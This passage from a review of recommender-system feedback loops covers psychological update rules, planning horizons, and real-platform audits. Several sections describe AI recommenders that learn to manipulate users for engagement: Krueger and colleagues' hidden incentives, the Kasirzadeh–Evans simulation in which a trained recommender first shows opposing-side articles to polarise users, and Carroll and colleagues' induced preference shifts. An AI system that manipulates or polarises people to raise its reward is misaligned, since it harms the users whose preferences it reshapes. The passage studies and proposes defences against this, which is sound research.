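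In this model, the system can easily obtain high ratings by finding something the user likes a little and recommending it repeatedly until it becomes a favourite. If several users' preferences are closest to the same item, they all end up with the same preference. Dean and Morgenstern call this "mode collapse", and it reduces variety even when users do not split into opposing camps.

They also design random feeds that keep preferences nearly still. Suppose two items lie 20 degrees from a user's preference, on opposite sides. Repeating either one would eventually turn the preference the full 20 degrees toward it. Choosing between them with equal probability makes their pulls cancel on average. Random choice cannot cancel pulls this way in the model of Jiang and colleagues, where interest in one item has no effect on interest in another.

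The method requires a varied set of items and users who become less sensitive over time. It also requires the user's initial preferences, which are difficult to measure because every recommendation used to measure them may change them. Dean and Morgenstern give conditions under which the system can infer the initial preferences from the user's responses.

### Rules taken from psychology

Curmei and colleagues start from effects that psychologists have already studied and write an update rule for each. In the rules below, π is the user's preference, v is the item and γ is the strength of the effect.

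Mere exposure is people's tendency to like what is familiar. It moves the preference part of the way towards whatever appears:

π(t+1) = π(t) + γ·(v − π(t))

Hedonic adaptation is the tendency of satisfaction to return to its usual level. It moves the preference towards a fixed baseline, whatever the feed contains:

π(t+1) = π(t) + γ·(baseline − π(t))

Operant conditioning is learning from reward and disappointment. If an item is better than the user's recent average, the preference moves towards it, and if it is worse, the preference moves towards its opposite:

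π(t+1) = π(t) + γ·|surprise|·(±v − π(t))

In one cited experiment, each extra exposure to pictures of an invented product raised its attractiveness by about 0.2 points on a seven-point scale, but by only 0.03 when the display drew attention to how unfamiliar the product was. In another, listeners' enjoyment of a song fell by 15 points out of 100 between the tenth second and the end of the first minute. Repetition can increase liking or reduce it, and experiments this short can't show which effect would dominate over months of using a feed.

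Suppose Ana's interest in accident videos is 0.3, her feed shows nothing else, and these videos have a value of 1. Mere exposure at a strength of 0.1 raises her interest to 0.76 after ten videos and 0.97 after thirty, but never past 1. Hedonic adaptation with a baseline of 0.3 keeps her interest at 0.3. If both effects are equally strong, her interest settles at 0.65, halfway between 0.3 and 1. This combination is mathematically the same as the anchored model of Rossi and colleagues, with the initial opinion as the baseline.

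Operant conditioning produces cycles of interest. When the videos are better than Ana expected, her interest rises, but so do her expectations. Once her expectations have caught up, a slightly dull video lowers her interest, which makes the next one disappointing too, and her interest collapses. After a long dull period, her expectations are low enough for a video to exceed them again. Curmei and colleagues found no record of such cycles in the psychological studies they reviewed, so their formula may be wrong to predict them.

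Curmei and colleagues prove that preferences stay within limits under any combination of these rules. They criticise the model of Jiang and colleagues for predicting unlimited interest, which they find implausible. That criticism is hasty, because Jiang and colleagues show that their results also hold on a scale with fixed ends, where degeneracy means approaching one end. Curmei and colleagues argue more convincingly that real users are unlikely to choose a single type of content with near certainty.

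The limits on how far users can move in their own work also come from how they wrote the rules. Each rule moves the user part of the way towards a target, so the user can never go beyond the most extreme target. The result can still be extreme, because under mere exposure the user ends up wherever the feed is.

### Boredom, outside sources and cutting back

Boredom makes a loop self-correcting when an item becomes less appealing as it reappears. Dean and Morgenstern describe this effect as negative feedback and leave it out of their model. Whether the wider loop corrects itself also depends on how the recommender responds, as with the bored viewer described earlier.

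Outside sources act as extra targets. If a balanced newspaper, with a value of 0, influences Ana as strongly as the accident videos, mere exposure takes her interest to 0.5 instead of 1. Her friends, her job and her earlier beliefs can have the same effect.

Users can also click less when they notice that they are changing. *The Feedback Loop Between Recommendation Systems and Reactive Users* (Mollabagher and Naghizadeh, 2025) modifies the anchored model so that only the posts a user opens influence their opinion. When the user ignores a post, their opinion moves back towards where it started.

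In the main example, the user starts at −1, every recommendation is at +1, and time runs in blocks of eight recommendations. A user who opens everything ends up at about 0.38, on the other side of the issue. A user who opens half as many in each block as in the one before eventually opens none and returns to −1. A third user opens fewer only after finishing a block more than 0.1 away from the original view. With the example's weights, this user ends up opening two of every eight recommendations and finishes each block at about −0.99.

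But after the second of those posts, this user's opinion is briefly at 0.32. A researcher who measured it then would conclude that the feed had converted the user, while one who waited until the end of the block would find almost no effect.

The strategy depends on people remembering their original view accurately and noticing when they have moved away from it. That seems reasonable for someone who realises they have become angrier since joining a platform, but less so when the change takes years. The strategy also depends on unopened posts having no effect. In the model of Rossi and colleagues, a headline is enough to move Ana's opinion, so she could not protect it by refusing to click.

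### Do most loops reach a balance?

In *Communicative Feedback Loops in the Digital Society*, the communication scholar Damian Trilling argues that such loops usually reach a balance. This need not contradict Jiang and colleagues, because their theorems apply only if people respond in a certain way. The strong theorem requires an average outward push that persists at the extremes, and an outside influence that grows with distance would remove that push.

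To illustrate how, we can add a pull towards indifference to the rule of Jiang and colleagues, whose model doesn't include one. Each time an accident video appears, Ana's other activities reduce her interest by a fixed percentage. With δ at 0.01 and a starting interest above zero, her interest settles as follows.

| Interest lost each time | Where interest settles | Share of videos clicked |
|---|---|---|
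| None | Never settles | Approaches 100% |
| 0.2% | 4.9 | 99% |
| 0.4% | 1.8 | 85% |
| More than 0.5% | 0 | 50% |

Even the weakest pull in the table produces a balance, because the outward push cannot exceed 0.01 while the pull grows with distance. Trilling is therefore probably right that most loops settle, since most people have something else in their lives that competes with a feed. But a loop can also settle at a point where the user clicks on 99 per cent of accident videos, so for anyone worried about the effects of recommenders, where a loop settles matters more than whether it does.

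### From one user to a population

For their special case, in which each user keeps receiving one randomly chosen position, Lanzetti and colleagues also derive formulas for how far individuals move and how much the spread of opinion changes. Let w be the weight of a person's initial opinion in their long-run opinion, with the recommended position making up the rest. If initial opinions and recommended positions follow the same bell curve, with standard deviation σ, then

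long-run spread = σ·√(w² + (1−w)²)

typical individual shift = σ·√2·(1−w)

| Weight of initial opinion (w) | Change in spread | Typical individual shift |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | 1.41σ |
| 0.1 | −9% | 1.27σ |
| 0.5 | −29% | 0.71σ |
| 0.9 | −9% | 0.14σ |

The populations with weights of 0.1 and 0.9 would look identical in a poll, although individuals in the first moved nine times as far. Ana's weights in the anchored model give a w of 0.5, and a good poll would detect the narrowing in a population of people like her. The finding that individuals can shift while the population barely changes therefore applies mainly when people have weak anchors.

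The population's opinions also change visibly when the recommendations differ from them. In one simulation of 5,000 users, the recommended positions were centred at one end of the range of initial opinions, and the whole distribution moved towards them. In another, the recommended positions clustered around two opposite poles, but the system made a new recommendation every third step. Opinions eventually formed a single bell-shaped distribution because users kept receiving material from both sides.

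The users in these calculations never talk to each other. Mollabagher and Naghizadeh's *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (2025) adds a social network and one user who divides their chance of clicking by a fixed number whenever their opinion is more than a set distance from where it began. If clicking on every post would push this user's opinion past that distance, their chance of clicking eventually falls to zero. The rule never raises it again, so a temporary shift in opinion permanently reduces clicking.

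Even then, the feed can influence this user through friends. Suppose everyone starts at −1, every recommendation is at +1, and the weights are those of the earlier example. The friends open every recommendation and settle at about 0.38. The user who has stopped clicking, and listens only to these friends, settles at about −0.39 instead of returning to −1. An experiment that compared the friends with this user would find a difference of 0.77, although the feed's full effect on the friends is 1.38. It would miss the other 0.61 because the feed also moved the user by that amount, through the friends.

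### How to tell the rules apart

Because the models differ mainly in their rule for how the user's preferences change, researchers could learn most by testing that rule directly. An experiment could repeatedly show people a subject they mildly dislike, then stop showing it and keep measuring how much they like it. Mere exposure predicts that they would come to like the subject, while Dean and Morgenstern's rule predicts that they would dislike it more. The later measurements would show whether their attitudes move back toward where they started.

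| Rule for the user | Long-run result if the feed repeats one kind of item | Observation that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Clicks raise interest and refusals lower it (Jiang and colleagues, positive δ) | The click rate approaches 100% or 0% | People who already click almost every time become keener still |
| Liking runs ahead of the forecast (Kalimeris and colleagues) | Liking or dislike strengthens, ever more slowly | Resetting the system's profile of a user changes what the user likes |
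| Preferences turn towards liked items and away from disliked ones (Dean and Morgenstern) | The preference matches the item or its opposite | Repetition deepens an initial dislike |
| Mere exposure (Curmei and colleagues) | The preference matches the item | Repetition turns an initial dislike into liking, which lasts after the item disappears |
| Operant conditioning (Curmei and colleagues) | Interest rises and collapses in cycles | Interest falls when expectations have risen, although quality has not changed |
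| Hedonic adaptation (Curmei and colleagues) | The preference returns to its baseline | Different feeds lead to the same long-run preference |
| Anchored opinion (Rossi and colleagues) | The opinion settles between the initial view and the feed | The opinion moves back towards the initial view when the feed stops |
| Cutting back after drift (Mollabagher and Naghizadeh) | The opinion stays near the initial view or returns to it | People click less after their opinion moves, even on posts they now agree with more |

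## What the recommender is trained to maximise, and when changing the user pays

If people come to like what they see often, a recommender can get more clicks either by finding items that match a user's current tastes or by repeating an item until the user likes it. Which method its training favours depends largely on how far ahead the training counts clicks.

A myopic recommender maximises the user's next response, while a long-horizon recommender maximises the sum of responses over many steps. Either can cause an induced preference shift, a change in what a user wants that results from the system's choices. In a myopic system the shift is a side effect, because training gives a recommendation no credit for making later clicks more likely. Training a long-horizon system does give that credit, so it can reward the shift itself.

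### When a change of taste pays

Suppose a recommender can show Ana either item A, a series on energy policy, or item B, a series on reactor accidents. With invented numbers, A gets 0.6 clicks on average each time it appears. B gets 0.4 the first time and 0.9 each time after that, because Ana comes to like it after one showing.

| Steps that training counts | Clicks from always showing A | Clicks from always showing B |
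|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| 2 | 1.2 | 1.3 |
| 10 | 6.0 | 8.5 |

A myopic system always shows A, while a system that plans two or more steps ahead shows B, because B loses 0.2 clicks at the first step but gains 0.3 at every later one.

Real tastes usually change more slowly. If Ana had to see B thirty times before she liked it, the system would lose 6 clicks and need another twenty showings to make them up, so showing B would increase total clicks only if training counted more than fifty steps. Many long-horizon systems have no fixed end point and instead multiply the value of a click by a discount factor for each step of delay. In such a system, with a factor of 0.999, showing B would increase the discounted total even if Ana needed 900 showings.

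If B always earned 0.4, however often Ana saw it, the planning system would show A instead, so the change in Ana explains its choice of B. The myopic system shows A in either case. Repeatedly showing her A may still change Ana, but the myopic system would not have chosen A for that reason.

Planning further ahead can also remove an incentive to influence people. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes three effects of a longer horizon. The system can use slower forms of influence, has more time to recover what it initially loses by using them, and takes their long-term harm into account. Clickbait, for example, may win a click today but make the user trust the feed less tomorrow. A myopic system keeps choosing clickbait because it ignores that later loss, which a system with a longer horizon may avoid. This was one of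 YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons.

The second effect appears in their example of a user called Bob, whom a system can expose to conspiracy theories. By Bob's original preferences, the first exposure is worth −100. It turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who values each further exposure at +100, so the total reward becomes positive at the third step. Carroll and colleagues consider cases with two possible sets of preferences and a one-way change between them. They prove that if the system can earn a higher long-run average reward after the change than it ever could without it, the change is worthwhile for a system that plans far enough ahead, however large the initial loss. For Ana, the average is 0.9 after the change and 0.6 without it.

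### Hidden incentives to change the audience

A system trained to maximise only immediate reward can still learn to act in ways that increase later reward. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) studied how this can happen in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*. "Auto-induced distributional shift" is their term for a change that an algorithm causes in its own future inputs. A news recommender could cause one by changing readers' interests or by driving some readers away, and either might make later clicks easier to predict.

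In their terms, a system has an incentive for any behaviour that would improve its score. The incentive is hidden if the system would not learn the behaviour even with unlimited training, and revealed if it would. Engineers who change the training method can therefore reveal an incentive by accident, even if they keep the same goal.

Krueger and colleagues built two simple tests for this. In one, a program repeatedly guesses two random numbers that average zero, so the best guess for each is zero. But if it guesses above 0.5 for one, the other becomes perfectly predictable next time. A program that accepts a larger error now to get a smaller one later fails the test.

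The other test is a version of the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player either cooperates or defects. In this version, the program plays against its own previous move.

| Previous move | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always raises the current round's reward by 0.5 and lowers the next round's by 1. Since the researchers set the program to maximise only the current reward, it should defect.

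Programs trained with simple methods passed both tests. The researchers then added population-based training, which runs many copies of a program at once and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Large populations often failed. A copy that had cooperated in one round was more likely to get a high reward in the next, so selection could favour cooperative copies even though no copy planned ahead.

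Q-learning, a common method that estimates the value of each possible action from experience, failed without any selection. Even when set to ignore future rewards, it cooperated 80 to 90 per cent of the time in three of five runs. The program usually repeated its last move, so its estimates came mostly from cooperation that followed cooperation and defection that followed defection. This made cooperating look better than it was.

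Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news recommender with several types of reader. Whenever an article took the top position for one type, those readers became more interested in its topic, and more or less likely to return depending on how much the article interested them. Training with selection among twenty copies of the recommender made its predictions accurate sooner, but it also changed readers' interests and the mix of readers faster. After a few hundred steps, usually only one type of reader was left. Among recommenders that were more than 60 per cent accurate, those trained with selection caused more change than equally accurate ones trained without it, so better prediction alone does not explain the difference.

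The researchers built these changes into the simulated readers, so the experiment shows only that selection can speed up the changes. They also tried a remedy called context swapping, which keeps moving each copy to a different environment. If one copy's actions worsen its own results now for a later benefit, another copy gets that benefit. Context swapping worked well in the two simple tests but not in the news simulation.

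### User tampering

*User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2021) studies recommenders that plan ahead. They are trained with reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible over time. Kasirzadeh and Evans call it "user tampering" when such a recommender changes a user's opinions to get more engagement later.

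They drew the recommender as a causal diagram and looked for paths from a recommendation to a later reward. One path runs through the user's opinions, because a post can change an opinion, which then affects later clicks. Tampering is "learnable" if the system could raise its expected reward along this path. The system "exploits" tampering if it makes a recommendation that it would not have learned to make if recommendations had no effect on what users later wanted. By this test, the planning system in the example exploits the change in Ana's taste for item B.

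The definition also covers harmless influence. Suppose a system avoided clickbait to keep a user interested in the feed. This would count as tampering, because the system would behave differently if the user's interest could not change. The definition identifies influence that training has rewarded, but whether that influence is bad has to be judged separately.

Kasirzadeh and Evans trained a recommender with Q-learning on five simulated users to see whether it would learn to tamper with them. Each session had thirty recommendations, and the discount factor was 0.999. Every article came from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. The most left-wing user began with a 40 per cent chance of clicking on a left-wing article and a 10 per cent chance of clicking on any other. Each right-wing article shown to a left-wing user multiplied that user's chance of clicking on left-wing articles by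 a random factor that averaged more than 1, up to a maximum chance of 75 per cent. Right-wing users responded to left-wing articles in the same way. The researchers based this rule on studies in which seeing opposing views made people more polarised.

Suppose the factor is 1.2, a value chosen here for illustration. Replacing one left-wing article with a right-wing one loses the system 0.3 clicks but raises the user's chance of clicking on later left-wing articles from 0.40 to 0.48. The swap increases total expected clicks if the system later shows at least four more left-wing articles.

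The trained system learned a strategy with three stages. With left-wing users, it spent roughly the first quarter of the session identifying their politics. It then showed them mainly right-wing articles for another quarter, and mainly left-wing articles for the rest. It did the reverse with right-wing users. It could not polarise the centrist, who mostly received centrist articles. The same stages appeared with four users it had not been trained on.

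A much cruder recommender earned a similar reward. It chose the first ten articles at random and then kept to whichever source had the best click rate. Kasirzadeh and Evans find this worrying, because training repeatedly led to tampering although other strategies did nearly as well. The result also suggests that a platform might lose little engagement by preventing tampering. However, the cruder recommender would also polarise users somewhat, because its random phase would include about three articles from the opposing side, so the comparison is imperfect.

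This simulation, like the news simulation, has its central effect built in. It shows that a standard algorithm can find a manipulative strategy if people respond this way, but it is not evidence that they do.

Kasirzadeh and Evans also considered remedies for reward tampering, in which a system interferes with the calculation of its own reward. Most do not prevent user tampering, because a recommender that tampers with users leaves the calculation intact and earns real clicks from people it has changed. One remedy that might work in principle is to reward the system according to what a model of the user's earlier preferences predicts, instead of counting actual clicks. But if the user then became interested in politics for reasons unrelated to the recommender, the system would go on treating them as uninterested.

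### Estimating and penalising the shift

*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) proposes a less rigid version of that remedy. Companies would forecast before launch how a recommender would change people's preferences, and then train it to avoid changes that look suspicious.

The forecast has to come from logs, which record the lists that people saw and the items they chose, but not their preferences. Carroll and colleagues therefore assume a rule that connects the two. As in matrix factorisation, a list of numbers for the user's preference and another for the item together give the item's value to the user. The higher the value, the likelier the user is to choose that item. A neural network reads a user's history and estimates the probability of each possible preference. Combining these estimates with the assumed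 rule gives a prediction that the researchers can check against the user's next choice:

P(next choice) = Σ P(choice | preference, list) × P(preference | history)

The sum runs over all possible preferences. During training, the network adjusts its estimates until they predict choices well.

To forecast the effect of a new recommender, the researchers use it to generate a list, simulate the user's choice, add both to the history and repeat. Some users' preferences may already have changed under the old recommender. For these users, a second network estimates their initial preferences from their later choices, so the researchers can simulate what would have happened if the new recommender had been in place from the start.

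To decide which changes look suspicious, Carroll and colleagues use two baselines, the user's initial preferences and "natural preference shifts", which are the changes that would occur if a recommender chose items at random. They would have preferred to compare users with people who could see everything available and choose freely, but nobody can collect data on such people, so they use the random recommender to approximate having no recommender.

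Their training objective then adds three scores with equal weight:

total = value by induced preferences + value by initial preferences + value by natural preferences

All three terms score the same chosen items. A system that changes users until they like what it shows them does well only on the first term.

For the test, the researchers generated 10,000 sequences of ten choices from simulated users. They represented each user's preference as a direction on a circle, and all users started near 130 degrees. Preferences drifted towards whatever users expected to enjoy more, given the lists they had been receiving. Users with preferences in some parts of the circle chose more consistently, so a recommender could score higher by moving users there.

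| Training | Value by induced preferences | Value by initial preferences | Value by natural preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-horizon, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Myopic, with penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 |
| Long-horizon, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

Without the penalty, the long-horizon recommender scored 7.49 by the preferences it had induced and −0.08 by the ones users started with. These users ended up enjoying items they would originally have considered worthless. With the penalty, the scores were 5.28 and 6.21. The unpenalised myopic system also has a wide gap between these two scores, which shows that a recommender can shift preferences substantially even when it isn't rewarded for doing so.

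The penalty lowers engagement from 7.49 to 5.28, a fall of almost 30 per cent, which Carroll and colleagues describe as slight. Few companies would accept that loss without being forced to. The total of the three scores rises from about 6 to about 16, but this is weak evidence that users are better off, because the researchers trained the penalised system to maximise that total.

These figures come from recommenders trained directly on the simulated users, whose true preferences the researchers could read. A company would have to rely on the network's estimates. For the unpenalised long-horizon system, the estimated value by users' initial preferences was 1.28, but the true value was −0.08. The estimates were still higher for the penalised system, so a company would have chosen correctly between the two but underestimated how far the worse one shifted users' preferences.

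With real users, the weakest part of the method is its assumed rule for how preferences lead to choices. If the rule is wrong, the network may interpret a change in what people click as a change in what they want, and there is no log of true preferences to correct the error. Accurate predictions of choices give some reassurance, and the estimates held up fairly well when the researchers deliberately used a slightly wrong rule. But they tested the method only on simulated users, in a setting designed so that changing preferences would help the recommender meet its training objective.

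### Do deployed recommenders plan ahead?

One objection is that most recommenders in use are myopic. They are built to maximise immediate responses, so they aren't rewarded for changing users. X's published ranking formula supports this, since it has no term for how a post will affect the user's later responses. If a post in Ana's feed on X makes her more afraid of reactors, the formula doesn't rank the post higher for that effect.

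But large companies have also used long-horizon training. Kasirzadeh and Evans point to a reinforcement learning platform that Facebook described in 2018. In 2022, Carroll and colleagues called optimising for long-term engagement a growing trend, with notable work at YouTube and Meta. A 2023 paper by Cai and colleagues describes using reinforcement learning to bring users back to a "billion scale" short-video service. These examples do not show what share of today's recommendations comes from systems that plan ahead.

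Generative recommenders, a newer design, produce the next items directly instead of scoring a list of candidates. They can still be either myopic or long-horizon, depending on whether their training rewards only the next response or later ones too.

A company may also introduce a longer horizon unintentionally. Suppose engineers try several myopic versions of a feed for three months each and keep the one that brings users back most often. If one version changes users in a way that makes them return, the company will tend to select it, much as population-based training selected cooperative programs. This is an inference from experiments by Krueger and colleagues, who did not study companies. Even when the formula is myopic, then, the wider process may reward changing users.

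The objection weakens the case that recommenders now follow deliberate strategies like the three-stage one in the tampering simulation. It weakens much less the case that they change users as a side effect, because that requires no planning.

### Whose preferences should judge the result

Any penalty on preference change needs a standard for judging the change. In the example of Ana's two items, we can assume for simplicity that clicks measure what she values. By her initial preferences, ten showings of B are worth 4 and ten of A are worth 6. By the preferences she has after coming to like B, ten showings of B are worth 9. The recommender therefore served her worse by her initial preferences but much better by her later ones.

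The numbers would be the same if B were a series on classical music that Ana was later glad to have discovered. Carroll and colleagues make the same point about Bob. A different story with the same mathematical structure can make the influence seem desirable, so they doubt that a formula can identify the right standard from the structure alone. Their 2024 paper compares eight candidate standards.

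| Standard | Preferences that judge each step | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time | Those the user has at that step | It rewards turning Bob into a conspiracy theorist |
| Final | Those the user has at the end | It approves any influence that the user ends up endorsing |
| Initial | Those the user had at the start | It can trap people in views they would have outgrown |
| Natural shifts | Those the user would have had without the system | It gives up on helping people to improve on that course |
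| Constrained real-time | Those the user has at that step, with any departure from the natural course forbidden | It often allows the system to do nothing at all |
| Myopic | Those the user has now, with later steps ignored | It still favours clickbait, and the system is less capable |
| Privileged | One set that the designer considers correct | Somebody has to choose that set |
| Unambiguous desirability | Every set that the user could come to have | It often rules out everything except inaction |

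Judging a system by its users' initial preferences removes any reward for making them easier to please, but it can also strengthen harmful preferences. Suppose that Charlie, who uses a therapy chatbot, at first approves of his own unhealthy patterns of thought. A chatbot that maximises reward by his initial preferences would encourage those patterns, even if he would otherwise have come to question them. Asking Charlie again every few months may not help, because by then the chatbot may have reinforced his approval.

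This standard can even push people away from their initial preferences. In an example that Carroll and colleagues adapt from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man wants above all to be a poet but would hate being one. An assistant that follows his initial preferences should urge him to become a poet and keep him one, even though he would then value each further step at −10.

Relying on later preferences has the opposite weakness. People often judge better in hindsight, so their later views deserve some weight. But if only those views count, the most effective manipulation scores highest, because its victims are the most satisfied. Carroll and colleagues see a similar incentive in language models trained on users' approval.

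The preferences a person would have had otherwise seem like a compromise between these two, since they allow for ordinary change without giving the system credit for causing it. But this standard depends on how "otherwise" is defined. A random feed still exposes people to material, and a person without a recommender might have read newspapers, asked friends or gone to another platform, each with different effects. The preferences people would develop without the system also aren't always good for them. The would-be poet would keep his ambition if left alone, so under this standard too, the assistant would push him into a life he hates.

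Unambiguous desirability permits influence only if the outcome is at least as good as inaction under every set of preferences the user could come to have. When several policies qualify, Carroll and colleagues choose one that cannot be improved under one set of preferences without becoming worse under another. No version of the user is left worse off, but even a version that only manipulation could create can block a policy. Bob's preferences as a conspiracy theorist count as much as those he had before he used the system, and because the two sets conflict over everything the system could show him, it cannot show him anything.

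### Judging how the change came about

All eight standards apply to outcomes. Ammann (2023) instead asks, in *Premise one* and the posts that follow it, whether the process of change was legitimate. The main test is how far people determined the process themselves and whether they could have slowed, stopped or redirected it.

Three people who come to love jazz illustrate the idea. Daniel suspects that he is missing something, so he listens carefully and goes to concerts until he appreciates the music. Elsa joins a cult that worships jazz and uses drugs and psychological pressure to make its members love it. Both end with the same taste, but only Daniel's change seems legitimate. Finley comes to love jazz after a recommender shows him many videos about it. Finley did not set out to explore jazz, and the recommender's owner cared more about revenue than about broadening users' tastes. But nobody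 coerced Finley, and Ammann considers the case neither clearly legitimate nor clearly illegitimate.

The test explains what is wrong with Elsa's case without requiring us to judge jazz. Unfortunately, it settles the least about recommenders. It also excludes some changes that people would welcome, such as one that works only if they give up the chance to turn back. Ammann accepts this limitation and presents self-determination as a starting point for a fuller account.

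The approach also gives a reason not to freeze people's preferences. *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment*, a workshop abstract with the same three premises, holds that AI systems should neither cause illegitimate changes in values nor prevent legitimate ones. A feed that kept Ana's opinion of nuclear power unchanged would fail this standard if she was trying to make up her mind.

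A platform could tell users when their feed has moved towards a subject, let them reverse the move, and record whether they do. But many people leave such controls alone out of habit, so if a user doesn't reverse the move, that is poor evidence that they chose it.

### Limits on influence

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, combine judgements of process and outcome. They argue that people have several layers of preference, from momentary wants and practical goals to identity and lasting values, and that interaction with technology helps to form all of them. Since a system cannot avoid having some influence, they propose that it should promote a person's well-being within five constraints:

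- **Inner coherence.** The system should not set the layers against each other, for example by feeding a momentary want that undermines a lasting commitment.
- **Reflective endorsement.** The person should not, looking back, wish that things had gone differently.
- **Bounded influence.** Preferences should not move too far from the course they would have taken under a baseline.
- **Epistemic integrity.** Factual errors that affect what a person wants should not grow.
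- **Empowerment under uncertainty.** The less sure the system is of what a person wants, the more it should keep their options open.

Each covers a gap in the others. A manipulated user might endorse the result in hindsight, but the limit on influence could still rule out the manipulation. The constraint on factual errors would catch a feed of accurate accident reports that left Ana overestimating the risk, but not one that made her obsessed with reactors while her estimate of the danger stayed correct.

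The limit on influence is the easiest to examine, because Kanwal and Tran write it as a formula. If Δ(t) is the distance between a person's expected preferences under the system and under the baseline, then

Δ(t) ≤ δ at every step, and Σ Δ(t) ≤ B

where δ and B are limits that somebody has to set. They intend δ to restrict the speed of change, but as written it restricts the size of the gap, so a sudden jump to the limit would pass.

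Using expected preferences causes a larger problem. In Rossi and colleagues' model, a neutral reader was equally likely to end up on either side, so the expected opinion was the same as with a random feed. The formula would show no influence on this reader, even though the recommender was certain to change the reader's opinion. Comparing the full range of possible outcomes instead of the averages would correct this.

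Kanwal and Tran suggest that the baseline should vary with the setting. For an educational system, they would compare a student's development with what a human tutor would have achieved, since a tutor is supposed to change what students care about. They also admit that comparison with no intervention breaks down when a person is already on a harmful course, such as addiction. By this measure, a feed that left a gambler's habit as it would have been without the feed would have no influence, while one that helped the gambler to stop might exceed the limit. Designers who preferred the second feed would have to say openly that some changes in what people want are improvements.

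## What experiments on real platforms have found

In the models and simulations, a feed changes the people who use it. Researchers have tested parts of this assumption on X, YouTube, TikTok, Facebook and a Chinese short-video service. Most of their experiments examine one step in the loop: how engagement affects exposure, how exposure affects what users think, or how what they think affects engagement.

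### Audits with automated accounts

Researchers can test how a feed responds to behaviour by setting up accounts that watch videos according to a script and recording what the platform recommends. These "sock puppets" have no opinions, so these audits test only the platform's side of the feedback loop.

*YouTube, The Great Radicalizer?* (2022) describes an audit that trained sock puppet accounts on videos of one political ideology, then recorded their homepages and followed the "up next" recommendations from a starting video. Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, report that the audit used 100,000 accounts and found that recommendations became only slightly more extreme along the trail. Another audit, *YouTube's recommendation algorithm is left-leaning in the United States*, used 360 bots in six equal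 groups, from far left to far right, and reached the conclusion stated in its title.

Ibrahim, Jang and colleagues found a partisan skew in the opposite direction on TikTok in *Systematic partisan content skews in TikTok during the 2024 US elections* (2026). They ran 323 week-long tests over 27 weeks, using accounts that appeared to be in New York, Texas or Georgia. On the first day, most accounts played up to 400 videos favouring one party. For the next six days, they played whatever the For You feed offered. Republican accounts received about 11.5 per cent more content favouring their own side than Democratic accounts did. Democratic accounts received about 7.5 per cent more content from the opposing side than Republican accounts did, and much of it attacked Democrats.

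Likes, comments and other visible engagement did not explain the gap, and the researchers could not tell whether TikTok's ranking rules, the supply of videos or something else did. They had transcripts for only about a quarter of the recommendations, so they could not classify the rest.

The first day's viewing sharply increased political recommendations, which declined over the week but stayed above the level for accounts with no political training. Accounts created later in the campaign received more one-sided feeds than earlier ones. That trend doesn't show a feedback loop strengthening for individual users, because each account was new and lasted only a week.

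### What a partisan viewer would have watched anyway

An ordinary audit can't show whether a far-right viewer who receives far-right recommendations would have watched similar videos without them. Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2023) used real viewing histories to make that comparison in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*.

The researchers selected 125 histories of 120 videos each from a panel of American desktop users, deliberately including many heavy viewers of far-right channels. For each history, four bots watched the first 60 videos, so YouTube had the same record for all of them. One bot then watched the next 60 videos that the real person had watched. The other three followed recommendations, with one choosing the top video in the sidebar, one a random sidebar video and one a random homepage video. With repetitions,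 this produced 1,304 runs.

The bots that followed recommendations watched less partisan content than the bot that copied the person. The difference was small for centrists and large for heavy viewers of far-right videos. For the bot that always took the top sidebar video, ten extra far-right videos in the first half of the history widened the difference by about 0.03, on a scale where the standard deviation among videos was 0.08.

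A second experiment measured how quickly YouTube's recommendations adjusted when a viewer's habits changed. Bots watched 30 or 120 videos from a far-right viewer's history, then switched to a centrist's. Far-right videos disappeared from the sidebar after 30 to 40 videos from the centrist's history, regardless of how many the bots had watched before switching. A few remained on the homepage after 90, and they declined more slowly for bots that had watched 120 videos before switching.

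Hosseinmardi and colleagues conclude that what people watch on YouTube mostly reflects their own preferences. Their results are good evidence that, in early 2023, the recommender was not pushing far-right viewers further than they were already going. The results don't show how the recommender behaved before YouTube changed its algorithm in 2019, and the study's bots compressed months of viewing into two or three days.

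The experiment also does not rule out a reinforcing loop. The real viewers chose videos on YouTube while seeing its recommendations, so earlier recommendations may have helped form the preferences that the control bot copied. A feed can also be more moderate than its user and still reinforce the user's views. In the smoother version of the model of Ana's feed, the articles opposed the nuclear plant only nine-tenths as strongly as she did. The loop gain was still 0.45, because a balanced feed would have moved her much closer to neutrality.

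### Tweets that people engage with and tweets they want

In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) compared Twitter's ranking with what users said they wanted. In February 2023, 806 American users installed a browser extension that collected the first ten tweets in their personalised feed. The researchers also collected the ten latest tweets from accounts each person followed. Participants then rated all the tweets in random order, without labels showing which feed each came from.

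| Measure | Personalised feed compared with chronological feed, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed in tweets | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed in political tweets | +0.75 |
| Hostility towards the reader's political opponents or allies | +0.24 |
| Reader's feelings about political opponents after each tweet | −0.17 |
| Reader wants to see such tweets, all subjects | +0.06 |
| Reader wants to see such tweets, political only | −0.18 |

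Users slightly preferred the personalised feed overall, but they liked its political tweets less than those in the chronological feed. Twitter's tests had found that personalisation increased the time people spent on the platform. So the ranking was better at predicting use than at finding political tweets users wanted. *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026), the study of 715 users mentioned earlier, also traces the mismatch to what people engage with.

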